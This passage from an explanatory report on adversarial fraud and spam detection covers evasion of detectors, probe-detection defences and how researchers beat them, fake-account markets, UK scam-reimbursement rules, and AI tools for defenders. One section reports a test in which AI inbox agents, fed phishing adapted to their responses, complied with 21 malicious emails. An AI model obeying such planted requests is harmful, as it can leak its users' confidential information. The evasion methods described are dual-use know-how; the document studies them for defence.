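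Adding a model helps most when an attacker can't exploit its weakness and those of the other models at the same time, as when Incer and colleagues paired an ordinary detector with a monotonic one. Averaging several models doesn't achieve this if they all rely on the same easily changed features.

A detector can also make its decisions partly at random, so that the same payment may pass on one attempt and fail on another. The attacker then learns less from each probe. If some variants of a payment pass 40% of the time and others 60%, the attacker needs about 65 probes to tell which kind a variant is with about 95% confidence. Without the randomness, one probe would be enough. The extra probes are a serious expense for a card thief, though only a minor nuisance for a spammer.

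Adding randomness to a detector doesn't stop an attacker from averaging it out over many runs. Another of the thirteen defences compared an image with randomly altered copies of itself. A tailored attack cut its accuracy to 17%, and averaging over the randomness cut it to zero. A thief may not need to average, since a version of a fraudulent payment that passes 40% of the time can be profitable. Randomness also means the bank has to explain to honest customers near the threshold why a payment failed when it would have gone through a minute earlier.

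Keeping the detector secret has a similar effect. It forces attackers to probe the detector or train a stand-in, but every decision they observe reveals something about how it works. Carlini's attack needed only 785 queries to recover the secret mask in AI-Guardian. In the Milan study, knowing the bank's features brought attackers no consistent gain, but those with an exact copy of the model stole about 1.5 to 6.7 times as much as those with no inside knowledge, depending on the detector and the strategy. Protecting the model's weights is therefore much more important than protecting the list of features.

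A detector with an obvious weakness can be evaded even if it is kept completely secret. In Herzog and colleagues' test, an attacker who knew nothing about the features or scores added random code from harmless apps to malware until the detector let it through. On average, this got 62% of the malware past detectors that had no monotonic constraint, compared with 96% for the white-box attack. Secrecy reduces accuracy only slightly, but makes it harder for outside researchers to find weaknesses before criminals do.

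### Frequent retraining

A detector that nobody retrains gets worse even without a deliberate attack. Incer and colleagues' monotonic detector from February 2014 caught 57% of malware at first and 33% of the malware that appeared around June. The monotonic constraint protects against added harmless content, but it doesn't help the detector recognise new kinds of malware.

Herzog and colleagues ran a harder test of retraining, in which the attacker also adapted, over 30 months. Each month, the white-box attacker used the latest version of the detector to disguise all the malware. Analysts labelled the 400 apps that the detector classified with the least confidence, and the detector was retrained on them. The attacker got 100% of detected malware past the standard linear detector and 80% past a random forest, but only 26% past a neural detector called DRMD. Before the disguised apps entered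 the training data, the attack had succeeded every time against all three. Retraining can therefore help a lot against an attacker who adapts, but this depends on whether the model can learn from the disguised apps.

The simulated analysts always gave the right label, but a bank often doesn't know it missed a fraud until a customer complains. Suppose 100 frauds pass in a week and customers eventually report 80, 40 of them within that week. If the bank retrains at once and treats every unreported payment as genuine, it trains on 60 frauds labelled as genuine. If it waits for the remaining reports, only 20 are mislabelled, but its detector is out of date in the meantime.

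Retraining gives attackers a way to poison a detector, because every undetected fraud enters the training data as an example of normal behaviour. Of the six detectors in the Milan study, only the neural network did clearly worse when retrained weekly instead of every two weeks. With weekly retraining, the white-box attacker stole €729,000 to €914,000, depending on the strategy, compared with €461,000 to €555,000 with retraining every two weeks. This is consistent with poisoning, but a result from one detector is weak evidence.

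Paladini and colleagues also tried removing unusual payments from the training data before each update. This didn't consistently help, because the frauds imitated the victims' ordinary payments. Incer and colleagues' work on monotonic detectors doesn't solve the problem either, because it assumes that the attacker has not influenced the training data.

### How the designs compare

Monotonic classifiers offer the strongest guarantee, but only against additions. Cost-aware trees cover more kinds of change, but they depend on good estimates of how hard each change is for the attacker. The evidence for artificial frauds is the most relevant to a bank, although nobody has yet tested them against a thief who changes strategy in response. Secrecy and randomness help most when each probe is expensive for the attacker, so they are more useful to a bank than to an email provider.

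| Design | What the attacker needs | Main cost to the defender | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial frauds (Paladini and colleagues) | A copy of the model, or a different strategy | 13–83% more false positives | Partial: exact copy, same strategy |
| ProFraudGuard | Unknown | Repeated offline training | None reported |
| Monotonic classifier | A way to remove suspicious features | Lower detection, since innocent evidence no longer counts | Yes, white-box, additions only |
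| Cost-aware trees | The model, and money for the expensive changes | Lower accuracy if the assumed changes are too large | Yes, white-box, with the defenders' cost estimates |
| Ensemble | A disguise that fools most members | More computing | Yes, on images and malware; attackers broke several |
| Random decisions | Enough probes to average the results | Inconsistent treatment of honest customers | Yes, on images; attackers broke it |
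| Secret features or weights | Probes, or data for a stand-in | Less outside testing | Yes, with different levels of knowledge; it slowed attackers |
| Frequent retraining | New probes or a copy of each update | Labelling, and exposure to poisoning | Yes, on malware; results ranged widely |

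## Which designs around the model raise the cost of adapting?

The most useful designs make each failed attempt expensive, or stop the money from reaching the attacker after a fraud has passed the detector. Limits on what attackers can learn also help, though an attacker with plenty of cheap accounts can get round many of them. All of these designs work with a bank or platform's existing detector. They become more important as AI assistants improve, because an assistant mainly saves labour, which is often a small part of the cost of an attempt.

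### When an attempt pays

Suppose an attempted fraud succeeds with probability $p$ and then earns $V$. If it fails, the attacker loses an asset worth $B$, such as a stolen card or an established account. Every attempt also costs $k$ in labour. The attacker makes money on average if:

$$pV - (1-p)B - k > 0 \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad p > \frac{B+k}{V+B}$$

The table shows the success rate an attacker needs to break even, with invented numbers.

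| | $V$ | $B$ | $k$ | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $200 | $20 | $5 | 11.4% |
| Free labour | $200 | $20 | $0 | 9.1% |
| Dearer asset | $200 | $60 | $5 | 25.0% |
| Dearer asset, free labour | $200 | $60 | $0 | 23.1% |
| Small fraud | $20 | $2 | $5 | 31.8% |
| Small fraud, free labour | $20 | $2 | $0 | 9.1% |

An AI assistant that did all the work for free would lower the first attacker's break-even success rate by only about two percentage points. Tripling the price of the asset to $60 more than doubles that rate, and free labour then barely helps. At the original price, an attacker who succeeds 15% of the time makes $8 per attempt, or $13 with free labour. At $60, the same attacker loses $21 per attempt even with free labour.

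In small frauds, by contrast, labour is most of the cost. A $20 fraud that takes $5 of work must succeed almost a third of the time to break even, but only 9.1% of the time if the labour is free. Assistants should therefore change small, high-volume fraud more than the theft of large sums. Payment Expert (2026) reports that in Britain in 2025, confirmed fraud cases rose 11% to a record 4.06 million, while losses from unauthorised fraud, mostly on cards, fell 5% to £703.4 million. This pattern is consistent with the prediction, but it would also have appeared if banks had got better at stopping large payments.

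The formula leaves out some ways an assistant can help. Better variants raise $p$, and cheap labour lets an attacker make more attempts as well as lowering the cost of each one. The formula also assumes that the asset is still usable after a successful attempt. If the bank blocks the card soon afterwards, the thief spends $B$ on every attempt and needs a success rate of $(B+k)/V$ to break even, or 12.5% at the starting point.

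### Giving attackers less to learn from

If a payment is declined with a reason, such as a billing address that doesn't match the card, a thief knows what to fix. A bare "payment declined" leaves the thief guessing, but it does the same to honest customers, who will probably phone the bank. Vague refusals are therefore worth using only where an explanation would help an attacker. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* lists error codes that name the exact requirement a message failed, such as sender authentication. This helps spammers little, because knowing that Gmail checks a domain's list of authorised senders doesn't put a spammer on another company's list.

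Delaying feedback can be more effective than making it vague. In the earlier timing model, the variants used by the attacker with an assistant each last five days and take one day to replace, so the attacker has a working variant 83% of the time. Suppose a platform reveals its decisions three days late, and the attacker tests each new variant before using it.

- If flagged accounts can carry on posting until the platform acts, each variant does harm for eight days. The attacker then spends one day making the next and three days waiting for its test result, so the share is 8/12, or 67%.
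- If the platform hides flagged posts immediately but suspends the accounts three days later, the attacker spends those three days posting to nobody. The share falls to 5/12, or 42%.

Batched enforcement, in which a platform suspends many accounts together, makes it harder for an attacker to work out which action gave an account away. Hiding posts without telling their authors can also make this harder, but an attacker can easily notice by checking from a second account, and honest users whose posts the platform hides by mistake may not know they have anything to appeal. A bank has less room to delay or hide its decisions, since a thief can see whether the goods arrive.

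Per-account rate limits do little to slow an attacker when accounts are cheap. With a limit of 100 queries a day, a search that takes 675 queries would last a week on one account, but an attacker with seven accounts could finish it in a day.

### Recognising a series of probes

A long series of nearly identical probes looks suspicious even if each one looks harmless on its own. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that looks for such series in the queries sent to an image classifier. The system rounds off the pixel values of each incoming image, divides the image into short overlapping segments and computes a hash of each, a code that nobody can feasibly reverse. It uses a selection of these hashes as the image's fingerprint. A small change alters only the segments it touches, so two related probes have mostly the same fingerprint, while two honest users' photos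 hardly ever do.

The attacks used to test Blacklight normally needed thousands of queries. Blacklight recognised most of the attacks after two to six queries, and when it rejected every query it recognised, none of them succeeded. It compares each query with those from all accounts, so opening new accounts doesn't help the attacker. An older system kept a separate record for each account and banned any account that sent similar queries. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that got past the older system with fewer than 25 accounts, including one that needed an average of two accounts.

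The same researchers also defeated Blacklight and two similar systems by using rejections as feedback. Their method first sends queries that differ by varying amounts and notes which ones the system rejects, to learn how far apart two queries must be to look unrelated. It then spaces later queries just far enough apart and replaces any that are still rejected. With this method, at least one attack succeeded at least 99% of the time against every combination of defence and data they tested, whereas the standard versions of the attacks had never succeeded against Blacklight. Making the systems stricter forced attackers to send more queries, but the extra ones cost only $1 to $18 at the prices of commercial image services.

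Attackers who saw only the classifier's decision, as a thief does, did worse in some of the tests. Their success rates against Blacklight ranged from 38% to 93% on a large collection of photos, and some attacks took more than 27,000 queries. But one such attack on a malware classifier succeeded every time, with an average of 675 queries. That is cheap if a rejected query costs a fraction of a cent. If half of those queries each used up a $20 card, the search would cost $6,750, more than the thief in the table earns from 33 successful frauds.

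A system that never openly rejects a probe gives attackers less information. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, built one that answers suspicious queries as it would answer a failed evasion attempt, so the attacker can't tell whether a probe was recognised or simply failed. They used reinforcement learning to let the defence adjust its responses to the attack, and gave attackers the same ability. The table shows how often variants of HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the model's decisions, succeeded within 5,000 queries on small colour images.

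| Attack | Defence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 100% |
| Standard | Fixed rules | 7% |
| Learning | Fixed rules | 85% |
| Standard | Learning | 0% |
| Learning | Learning, best run for the attacker | 23% |
| Learning | Learning, best run for the defender | 1% |
| Feng and colleagues' | Blacklight | 50% |
| Learning | Blacklight | 78% |
| Feng and colleagues' | Trained on a different attack | 50% |
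| Feng and colleagues' | Retrained on this attack | 5% |

The fixed defence worked very well until the attacker adapted to it, much like the image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. The learning defence did much better. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues write that it can "fully withstand" Feng and colleagues' attack, but the last two rows show that in this test it did no better than Blacklight until they retrained it on that attack. It did transfer well in their other tests, but a defender can't train on an attack they haven't yet seen. Each figure also comes from only 100 test cases, so the true rate behind the 23% could easily be 15% or 30%.

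The defence lowered accuracy on honest users' images by less than half a percentage point. A bank or an email provider would find that difficult to repeat. Honest people rarely submit almost the same photo twice, but they buy the same coffee every morning, and a newsletter goes to thousands of readers in identical copies. Flagging by similarity alone would therefore catch much ordinary activity. A bank also can't freely give misleading answers, because approving a suspected fraud costs money and declining a genuine payment annoys a customer.

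An attacker can also use an AI assistant to make probes look unrelated. An image attack must stay close to the original picture, but a spammer can have the assistant reword every sentence so that no two test messages share a phrase. Defenders then have to link the probes through something the rewording doesn't change, such as the device, the web domain or the bank account that will receive the money.

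### What a fake account costs

Account merchants register fake accounts in bulk and sell them to spammers, so their prices show how much a platform's checks cost an attacker. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, with Twitter's permission. They also recorded advertised prices for accounts on other services, but couldn't tell which offers were scams because they didn't buy those accounts.

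| Account | Price each |
|---|---|
| Hotmail | $0.004–0.03 |
| Twitter, no confirmed email address | $0.03 on average |
| Twitter, confirmed email address | $0.047 on average |
| Facebook, no phone check | $0.10 |
| Facebook, phone verified | $0.45–1.50 |
| Google, phone verified | $0.03–0.50 |

Confirming an email address raised the price of a Twitter account by more than half, but from a base of only three cents. Phone verification raised prices much more. Within Facebook, which is the fairer comparison, phone-verified accounts cost 4.5 to 15 times as much as unverified ones. Thomas and colleagues say phone verification makes accounts up to 150 times as expensive, but that figure compares the most expensive verified Facebook account with the cheapest unverified Twitter account.

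How much a phone check adds to an attacker's costs depends on the price of a phone number. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, 2014) reports that prices for phone-verified Google accounts fell by 30–40% as the merchants selling them turned to free internet phone services. For a time, merchants could get 25 verified accounts for each CAPTCHA they solved. Google then blocked the numbers that merchants could get by solving a CAPTCHA and allowed only one account for each of the other internet numbers it knew about. Prices returned to their earlier level. In a batch of accounts bought in April 2014, the phone company behind most of the abuse accounted for 12% of numbers, down from 80%, and merchants had begun to find internet services that Google didn't yet know about.

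A platform can get an early warning by tracking what merchants charge for the text-message verification of fake accounts, because a sudden fall in price suggests that they have found a cheaper way round a check. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) describes an index that follows these prices daily for more than 500 platforms. According to the University of Cambridge, where the index is based, verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia in the year to July 2025. Suppose a fake account makes $1 after the cost of verification if the platform doesn't catch it, loses that cost if the platform does, and takes no paid labour. The spammer then breaks even if 9% of accounts survive at the British price, 21% at the American price and 83% at the Japanese price.

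The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. Honest people also have to pay for SIM cards and show identification, and those without the right documents may be unable to get a number at all. Blocking suspicious phone companies also hurts some real customers. At the phone company merchants abused most, 41% of Google's registrations were legitimate, and at the other heavily abused companies at least 91% were.

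Account age is a weaker signal than it seems, because merchants can create accounts and wait for them to age. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought accounts that had been stored for a median of 31 days, and one merchant's had been stored for almost a year. Merchants advertised the age of their accounts because platforms are slower to suspend older ones. An age requirement delays an attacker who needs a new kind of account today, but not one who bought a stock of them last year, and it also restricts every honest new user.

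Links between accounts were more useful against careless account sellers than careful ones. The larger sellers had thousands of internet addresses available on any one day, probably those of hijacked computers, and registered most accounts from an address they hadn't used before. Twitter eventually suspended only 5% of the unused accounts from sellers with their own web shops, but 57% of those from sellers on the freelance site Fiverr, who took less trouble to keep accounts separate. Blocking all shared addresses would also block legitimate users, since thousands of a mobile company's customers can appear to come from one address.

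The merchants' software built names and email addresses in recognisable patterns, which the researchers used to find several million more accounts. Twitter disabled 95% of the merchants' accounts in one operation, and 90% of the accounts the researchers bought immediately afterwards were already suspended. List prices didn't rise noticeably, but if only one account in ten works, a working account costs ten times the list price unless the merchant replaces the dead ones. The researchers warned that their method relied on merchants not knowing the patterns. An AI assistant could invent much more varied names, so platforms shouldn't expect this weakness to last.

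A second check of an account's email address or phone number is harder to prepare for than the first. Only 47% of the purchased Twitter accounts came with the password for their email address, so the buyers of the rest couldn't have confirmed it again. Account merchants typically kept access to a phone number for less than an hour, while honest users kept theirs for at least a month. A platform could recheck only the accounts it already suspects, which would spare most honest users the trouble.

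### The 2024 rules for bulk email

With sender authentication, complaints about a message count against the domain that really sent it. Google announced in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that from February 2024 bulk senders would have to authenticate their mail, make it easy to unsubscribe and keep complaints below a set level. Yahoo introduced similar requirements.

Google later reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, or 265 billion fewer in 2024, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Valimail sells authentication services, but the figures are Google's. They show a large gain in compliance but are much weaker evidence of a fall in spam. Google also counted 50% more bulk senders following good security practice, so part of the drop came from honest companies setting up their mail properly.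 Spammers can also authenticate newly registered domains. The rules change $B$ because a domain that draws complaints loses its reputation, and the spammer has to start again with another.

The burden fell mostly on legitimate senders, who had to change their technical settings or see Gmail slow down their mail. Changing the settings is a small job for a large company, and the error codes help. It may be harder for a club or charity with a long mailing list and nobody to maintain its email.

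### Stopping the money

Fraudsters who get past a detector still need a way to collect money. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced spam adverts for medicines, fake luxury goods and software from the message to the purchase. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A spammer can replace a blocked domain within minutes, but a shop that loses its bank has to find another one willing to process its card payments, which takes much longer and isn't made easier by rewriting the advert.

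In scams where the victim makes a bank transfer, the comparable bottleneck is the *mule account*, which receives the stolen money and passes it on. A receiving bank that closes mule accounts quickly makes each attempt more expensive, even if the sending bank never notices anything wrong with the payment.

A temporary hold gives a bank or customer time to notice a fraud that the detector scored as risky but not risky enough to block. Suppose the thief in the first table succeeds 15% of the time, and holds let the bank catch half the frauds that would have succeeded. The success rate falls to 7.5%, and the thief now loses $8.50 per attempt on average.

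A hold does less harm to an honest customer than a refusal, so a bank can apply it at a lower threshold. In the first section's example, the lower threshold flagged 19,980 legitimate payments, or 2% of them. Holding these would make them late, which is tolerable for most purchases but serious for someone paying a deposit on a home. Investigators who can check 100 cases a day would need more than 200 days to review all the held payments, so the bank would have to handle most of them with an automatic warning or a message to the customer. An attacker with free labour can make the queue longer by sending more attempts.

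Holds also work badly when the victim still believes the scammer. UK Finance (2026) says that victims of romance scams make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise what has happened. These victims will probably confirm a payment when the bank asks, but the repeated payments give the bank several chances to intervene.

### Making banks pay for scams

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most customers whom scammers trick into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, so the firm that hosts a mule account now loses money too. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible scams between October 2024 and March 2026. Firms rejected 3% of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care.

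The evidence on whether liability reduced fraud is more mixed. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, compared the first year of the scheme with 2023. The value of scams sent through the UK's main instant payment system was 21% lower, equivalent to £73 million a year, and the number of scam payments fell from about 40,000 to 35,000 a month. Across all transfer scams, including those outside the scheme, victims recovered 65% of their losses, up from 54%. Firms told the evaluators that the scheme had pushed them to add measures such as monitoring, warnings and payment holds.

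UK Finance, by contrast, counted a 19% rise in transfer scams in 2025. Most of the difference comes from how the two organisations date scams. Frontier Economics assigned each scam to the month when the victim paid, whereas UK Finance counts it when the bank closes the claim. An investment scam from 2023 can therefore appear in UK Finance's total for 2025. But Frontier's method misses recent scams that victims hadn't reported when it collected the data in December 2025, which makes the fall look larger than it was. UK Finance also includes business and international payments.

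The evaluation had no comparison group, because the rules applied to every firm at once. Its best evidence is that the share of payments, by value, that went to scammers fell by 43–88% at the five firms where it had been highest. At the five firms where it had been lowest, changes ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise. Stronger incentives at the worst firms would produce this pattern, but so would criminals moving from one bank's customers to another's, or chance, since a firm tends to improve after an unusually bad year. The Payment Systems Regulator says the fall was "due to the policy", which is a firmer claim than Frontier's conclusion that the scheme was at least partly responsible.

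Some criminals probably moved to two kinds of payment that the scheme doesn't cover. Losses from international transfer scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several fairly stable years. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, although they had already been growing before the rules took effect.

Whether the scheme is worth its cost depends partly on how much fraud it merely displaces. Frontier estimates that firms spend an extra £44–56 million a year on prevention, claims and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million. If the whole £39 million rise in international scams were displacement, the real reduction in fraud would be only £34 million, less than the firms' extra costs. That assumption is pessimistic, and the calculation omits the distress that prevented scams would have caused. Frontier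 also thinks that fraud would have grown without the scheme, partly because of AI. If so, its estimate of the benefit is too low.

Honest customers have faced more checks, mainly on international and cryptocurrency payments and on suspected mule accounts. Frontier found little evidence of wider harm, and use of instant payments kept growing. Frontier also found no sign that customers had become careless because they expected a refund, and only 24% of consumers knew the scheme existed.

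## Do defenders gain as much from the same models?

Defenders can use AI assistants to build detectors, judge what a message is asking for, investigate alerts and attack their own systems. They probably gain about as much as attackers do from help with coding and reading, but they take longer to put the results to use. The largest gains reported in payments come from models that companies trained on their own transaction records, and criminals can't rent those models.

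### Building detectors

Data scientists normally build a fraud detector by cleaning the records, choosing a type of model and tuning it. *SAGE* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives this work to three AI agents. The first summarises the data, the second picks a method and writes a training program, and the third improves the program for up to 20 rounds. In each round a language model reads the latest results, writes a diagnosis and edits the code.

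The researchers compared SAGE with three human fraud specialists and four automated methods on five datasets. SAGE won 24 of the 25 comparisons. The table gives F1 scores, which reflect both missed fraud and false alerts. The middle column shows how Claude Opus 4.7, the model that also ran SAGE, scored when it had to write the whole detector in one attempt.

| Dataset | Human specialists | Opus 4.7, one attempt | SAGE |
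|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 card payments | 0.858 | 0.830 | 0.867 |
| Simulated mobile payments | 0.877 | 0.495 | 0.997 |
| Online purchases | 0.777 | 0.330 | 0.782 |
| Bitcoin transactions | 0.964 | 0.932 | 0.966 |
| Telecom accounts | 0.951 | 0.830 | 0.955 |

SAGE's overall lead over the specialists was not statistically significant. It beat them clearly only on the simulated payments, where a near-perfect score may mean the agents found a pattern in how the simulator creates frauds. The paper's headline improvement of 41% is an average over all the rival methods, some of which failed badly on the harder datasets.

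Matching specialists is still useful if it takes much less time. Each round of SAGE needs two language model calls of 5 to 30 seconds each, so 20 rounds take at most about 20 minutes, plus the time to train the detectors. But a bank can't get the same result by just asking an assistant for a detector. On the telecom data, with no false positives allowed, a single attempt by Opus 4.7 caught 17% of fraud, while SAGE caught 94%.

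SAGE also worked nearly as well with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model that the researchers ran on their own servers. A bank could therefore use SAGE without sending customer records to another company. A criminal could use the same software, but would still lack the bank's payment records.

The test provides little evidence of how well the detectors would work against attackers who adapt. Chen, Liang and colleagues split each dataset at random, so the detectors were trained on frauds from the same period as those in the test, and nobody tried to evade the finished detectors.

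### Reading for intent

General-purpose models can read a message or a web page without anyone first deciding which features matter, but early ones were poor at recognising some kinds of fraud. Bitaab, Karimi and colleagues tested them in *SCAMNET* (2025) on fraudulent shopping sites, which send counterfeit goods or nothing at all. GPT-4 caught 91% of these sites but wrongly flagged 11% of legitimate shops, while an existing specialised classifier caught 90% and wrongly flagged under 4%. Showing GPT-4 one example of each kind of shop had much the same effect as raising the threshold for flagging a site. Its false positives fell to 1.5%, but it caught only 69% of the frauds.

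The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, by continuing its training on labelled examples from 2018 to 2021. The table shows the share of fraudulent shops each detector caught and, in brackets, the share of legitimate shops it wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Shops from 2018–2021 | Shops from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised classifier | 90.1% (3.7%) | 22.4% (7.5%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.4% (38.5%) | 84.6% (26.1%) |
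| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 99.1% (0.2%) | 95.6% (0.6%) |

Bitaab and colleagues attribute the older classifier's collapse partly to its reliance on features of web addresses, which scammers can easily change. The fine-tuned model also read the text of the page, and it lost little accuracy over the same period. This is good evidence that the model can handle ordinary concept drift, but weaker evidence that it can handle scammers who adapt to it, because the scammers in the sample had no reason to try to evade this particular model.

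Some models detect phishing emails much better than others. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious each email was, it flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails, including every AI-written one but only 81% of the ordinary phishing emails from online databases. GPT-4o flagged just 15% of the AI-written emails that the researchers had sent to real people. Claude flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails, but 18 is too few to establish a low false positive rate. A model that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate emails would have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting all 18 right.

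The rewriting experiments in an earlier section tested adaptive attacks only on older models. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested one on six models from 2026, each acting as an agent managing an inbox. All six handled every phishing email from public archives safely. The researchers then used software to adapt new emails to each model's responses. Qwen3.7-Plus, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 did much worse on the adapted emails, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash held up well. In total, the agents missed 51 of 180 phishing emails and complied with 21. The results on archived emails therefore didn't predict which models would resist an adaptive attacker.

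The agents saw the sender's address, the text and the links, but not the sender's history, which a large email provider would also check. The result is more worrying for people who let an agent answer their mail. A filter that makes a mistake delivers a bad message, whereas an agent may also send the attacker confidential information.

### What it costs to check every email

Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening 1,000 emails with a language model costs $3 to $9. Their automated phishing cost about 5 cents per email, including the domains used to send it. The defender therefore pays less per email than the attacker, but has to screen all the legitimate mail too. If one email in 1,000 is AI-written phishing, the defender spends $3 to $9 for about every 5 cents the attacker spends.

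Whether screening is worthwhile depends on the losses it prevents. Heiding and colleagues assume that a successful attack earns $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to one, a rate they borrowed from legitimate marketing. With 54% of recipients clicking, each phishing email earns the attacker about $1.70 on average. If victims lose as much as the attacker gains, screening pays for itself once roughly two to five emails in 1,000 are phishing of this quality. The researchers conclude that most models are probably already worth their cost.

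A provider could cut costs by using a cheap filter first and sending only the most doubtful 5% of mail to a language model. Screening would then cost 15 to 45 cents per 1,000 emails received. But the cheap filter may classify well-written, personalised phishing as harmless and not send it to the language model.

### What payment companies report

Payment companies have built *foundation models*, which learn general patterns from a large body of data and are then adapted to particular tasks. These models are trained on transactions instead of ordinary text. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes Revolut's model, which was trained on 24 billion events in the histories of 26 million users. A criminal can rent the latest AI assistant but can't assemble records on that scale.

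All the results below are the companies' own figures. Stripe says its model increased detection of card testing, in which thieves check which stolen cards work, by 64% at large businesses. The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model* gives the rates as 59% before and 97% after. *TREASURE* (Fan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that Visa's model improved detection of abnormal behaviour by 111% over the systems in use. That figure is hard to interpret without the original rate, since it could mean a rise from 10% to 21% or from 40% to 84%. Revolut also publishes only relative improvements, because it considers the absolute figures commercially sensitive.

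Detection rates should also be reported with false positive rates. *Meet Mastercard's new generative AI model* (Flinter, 2026) says, without giving figures, that the model is better at recognising rare but legitimate purchases, such as a wedding ring. TechInformed reports Mastercard's claim that an earlier product reduced false positives by over 85%.

The most informative test comes from Ant International, which runs a large payment platform. In *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned live payments to a new foundation model or one of two older models, and let each model act on the 0.5% of payments it scored as riskiest. For the first eight weeks, the models only scored payments. The new model's riskiest 0.5% contained 30% of the payments later confirmed as bad, compared with 7% for an XGBoost model that Ant regularly retrains. In the first section's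 example of 1,000 frauds among a million payments, the new model would flag about 16 honest payments for each fraud it caught, compared with 67 for the XGBoost model.

Ant's headline result is a 37.88% lower loss rate with the new model than with XGBoost, but that figure appears to cover all four months, including the eight weeks when none of the models intervened. Over the next ten weeks, when the models did intervene, the share of money that customers reclaimed through disputes was 28% lower with the new model, or 26% lower after adjusting for dates. These smaller figures are safer estimates of what the model achieved.

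Even these figures may be too high. If the new model blocked a thief, the thief could try again, and an older model would often check the new attempt. This would raise the older models' losses and make the new one look better by comparison. Thieves also had little reason to learn how to get past the new model while weaker ones handled much of the traffic.

Ant's model also needed fewer labels. On two groups of merchants, it did better with 25% of the labels than a model of the same design that had all the labels but no general training. This could let a bank respond to a new fraud after fewer customers have complained.

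### Rehearsing attacks and investigating alerts

A bank can attack its own detector far more easily than a thief can, because it has the model's weights and can try any number of test payments without losing a card. It could also give AI agents the detector's code and a working copy to practise on, as in AutoAdvExBench. Amazon's ProFraudGuard, described earlier, already trains a detector against attacks from a language model.

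DARPA, the US military's research agency, is applying the idea to money laundering. In its programme Anticipatory and Adaptive Anti-Money Laundering (A3ML), some teams invent laundering schemes and others build detectors to find them. Gruet, in *Researchers Seek to Catch Money Launderers* (2026), describes GROAT, a system that a University of Southern California team is developing to invent the schemes. GROAT works in four stages:

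1. It draws on a catalogue of basic steps, such as splitting a large deposit or recruiting money mules, with notes on what each step requires and how easily investigators could detect it.
2. It combines the steps into a complete scheme, allowing for complications such as mules who run off with the money.
3. It fills in banks, cities, currencies and people.
4. It generates the transaction records, emails and documents that the scheme would leave behind.

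The team prefers invented schemes because real cases are old by the time courts finish with them, and come only from launderers who got caught. GROAT can also produce schemes that nobody is known to have used, such as laundering through the currency of a new online game. Within three years, the team aims to make laundering too risky to be worthwhile. But Gruet reports no detection results, so nobody has yet shown that detectors trained this way find more real laundering. These detectors could instead learn quirks of the generator, and poor fake examples made Amazon's detector worse.

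There is less evidence on whether these models help analysts investigate alerts. An assistant could collect a customer's history and summarise why a payment looks odd, giving investigators more time to decide what to do. The fine-tuned scam-shop model writes reasons for each verdict, which an analyst can check before blocking a shop. None of the studies above measured how much time this saves, or how often a convincing but wrong explanation misleads the analyst.

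An assistant that investigates fraud also has to read text written by criminals, such as emails and payment references. Since some agents in the phishing test complied with malicious requests, a bank would be wise to let an assistant recommend closing an alert but not close it on its own.

### Better data against faster deployment

Defenders see far more than attackers. In one example from Ant's data, a fraudster switched cards after a first refusal, switched both card and device after a second, and got a payment through 120 seconds after the first attempt. The fraudster saw two refusals and a success. Ant could also see that all three attempts came from the same internet address, and could compare them with thousands of other histories.

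The same example shows the attacker's advantage, because two failures didn't matter once the third attempt worked. Attackers can discard a variant that fails, but a bank that wrongly blocks customers has to deal with their complaints. Automated phishing can also become profitable at a modest scale. Heiding and colleagues estimate that their tool would cost about $16,000 in labour to build and would pay better than ordinary work after 2,800 to 46,000 targets, depending on how many clicks lead to money.

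A detector also has to work quickly. Ant allows 250 milliseconds for its entire decision on a payment, and its model takes 47 of those on average. A single language-model call in SAGE took at least 5 seconds, or 20 times that limit. General-purpose models of that speed can help build a payment detector in advance or investigate its alerts afterwards, but they can't score each payment. Email providers have more time, since few people notice if a message arrives five seconds late.

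The slowest part of a defence is often getting a new detector into use. Ostroukhov and colleagues note that privacy rules and regulation limit which features a bank may use for some decisions. Heiding and colleagues add that organisations need infrastructure, policy changes and users' trust before they can deploy AI detection, while attackers need none of these. As an invented example, suppose a bank takes 10 days to collect labels for a new fraud, 5 to build a detector and 15 to test and approve it. In the earlier timing model, an attacker who needs one day to make each new variant would be undetected 97% of the time. If agents cut the building time to almost nothing, that share would fall only to 96%. If the bank also needed a quarter of the labels and tested and approved the detector in one day, it would fall to 78%.

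Some companies have shortened this process. During a wave of card testing, Stripe cut the time needed to launch an upgraded model from a day or two to an hour or less. But with faster approval, a faulty detector could block thousands of honest customers before anyone notices.

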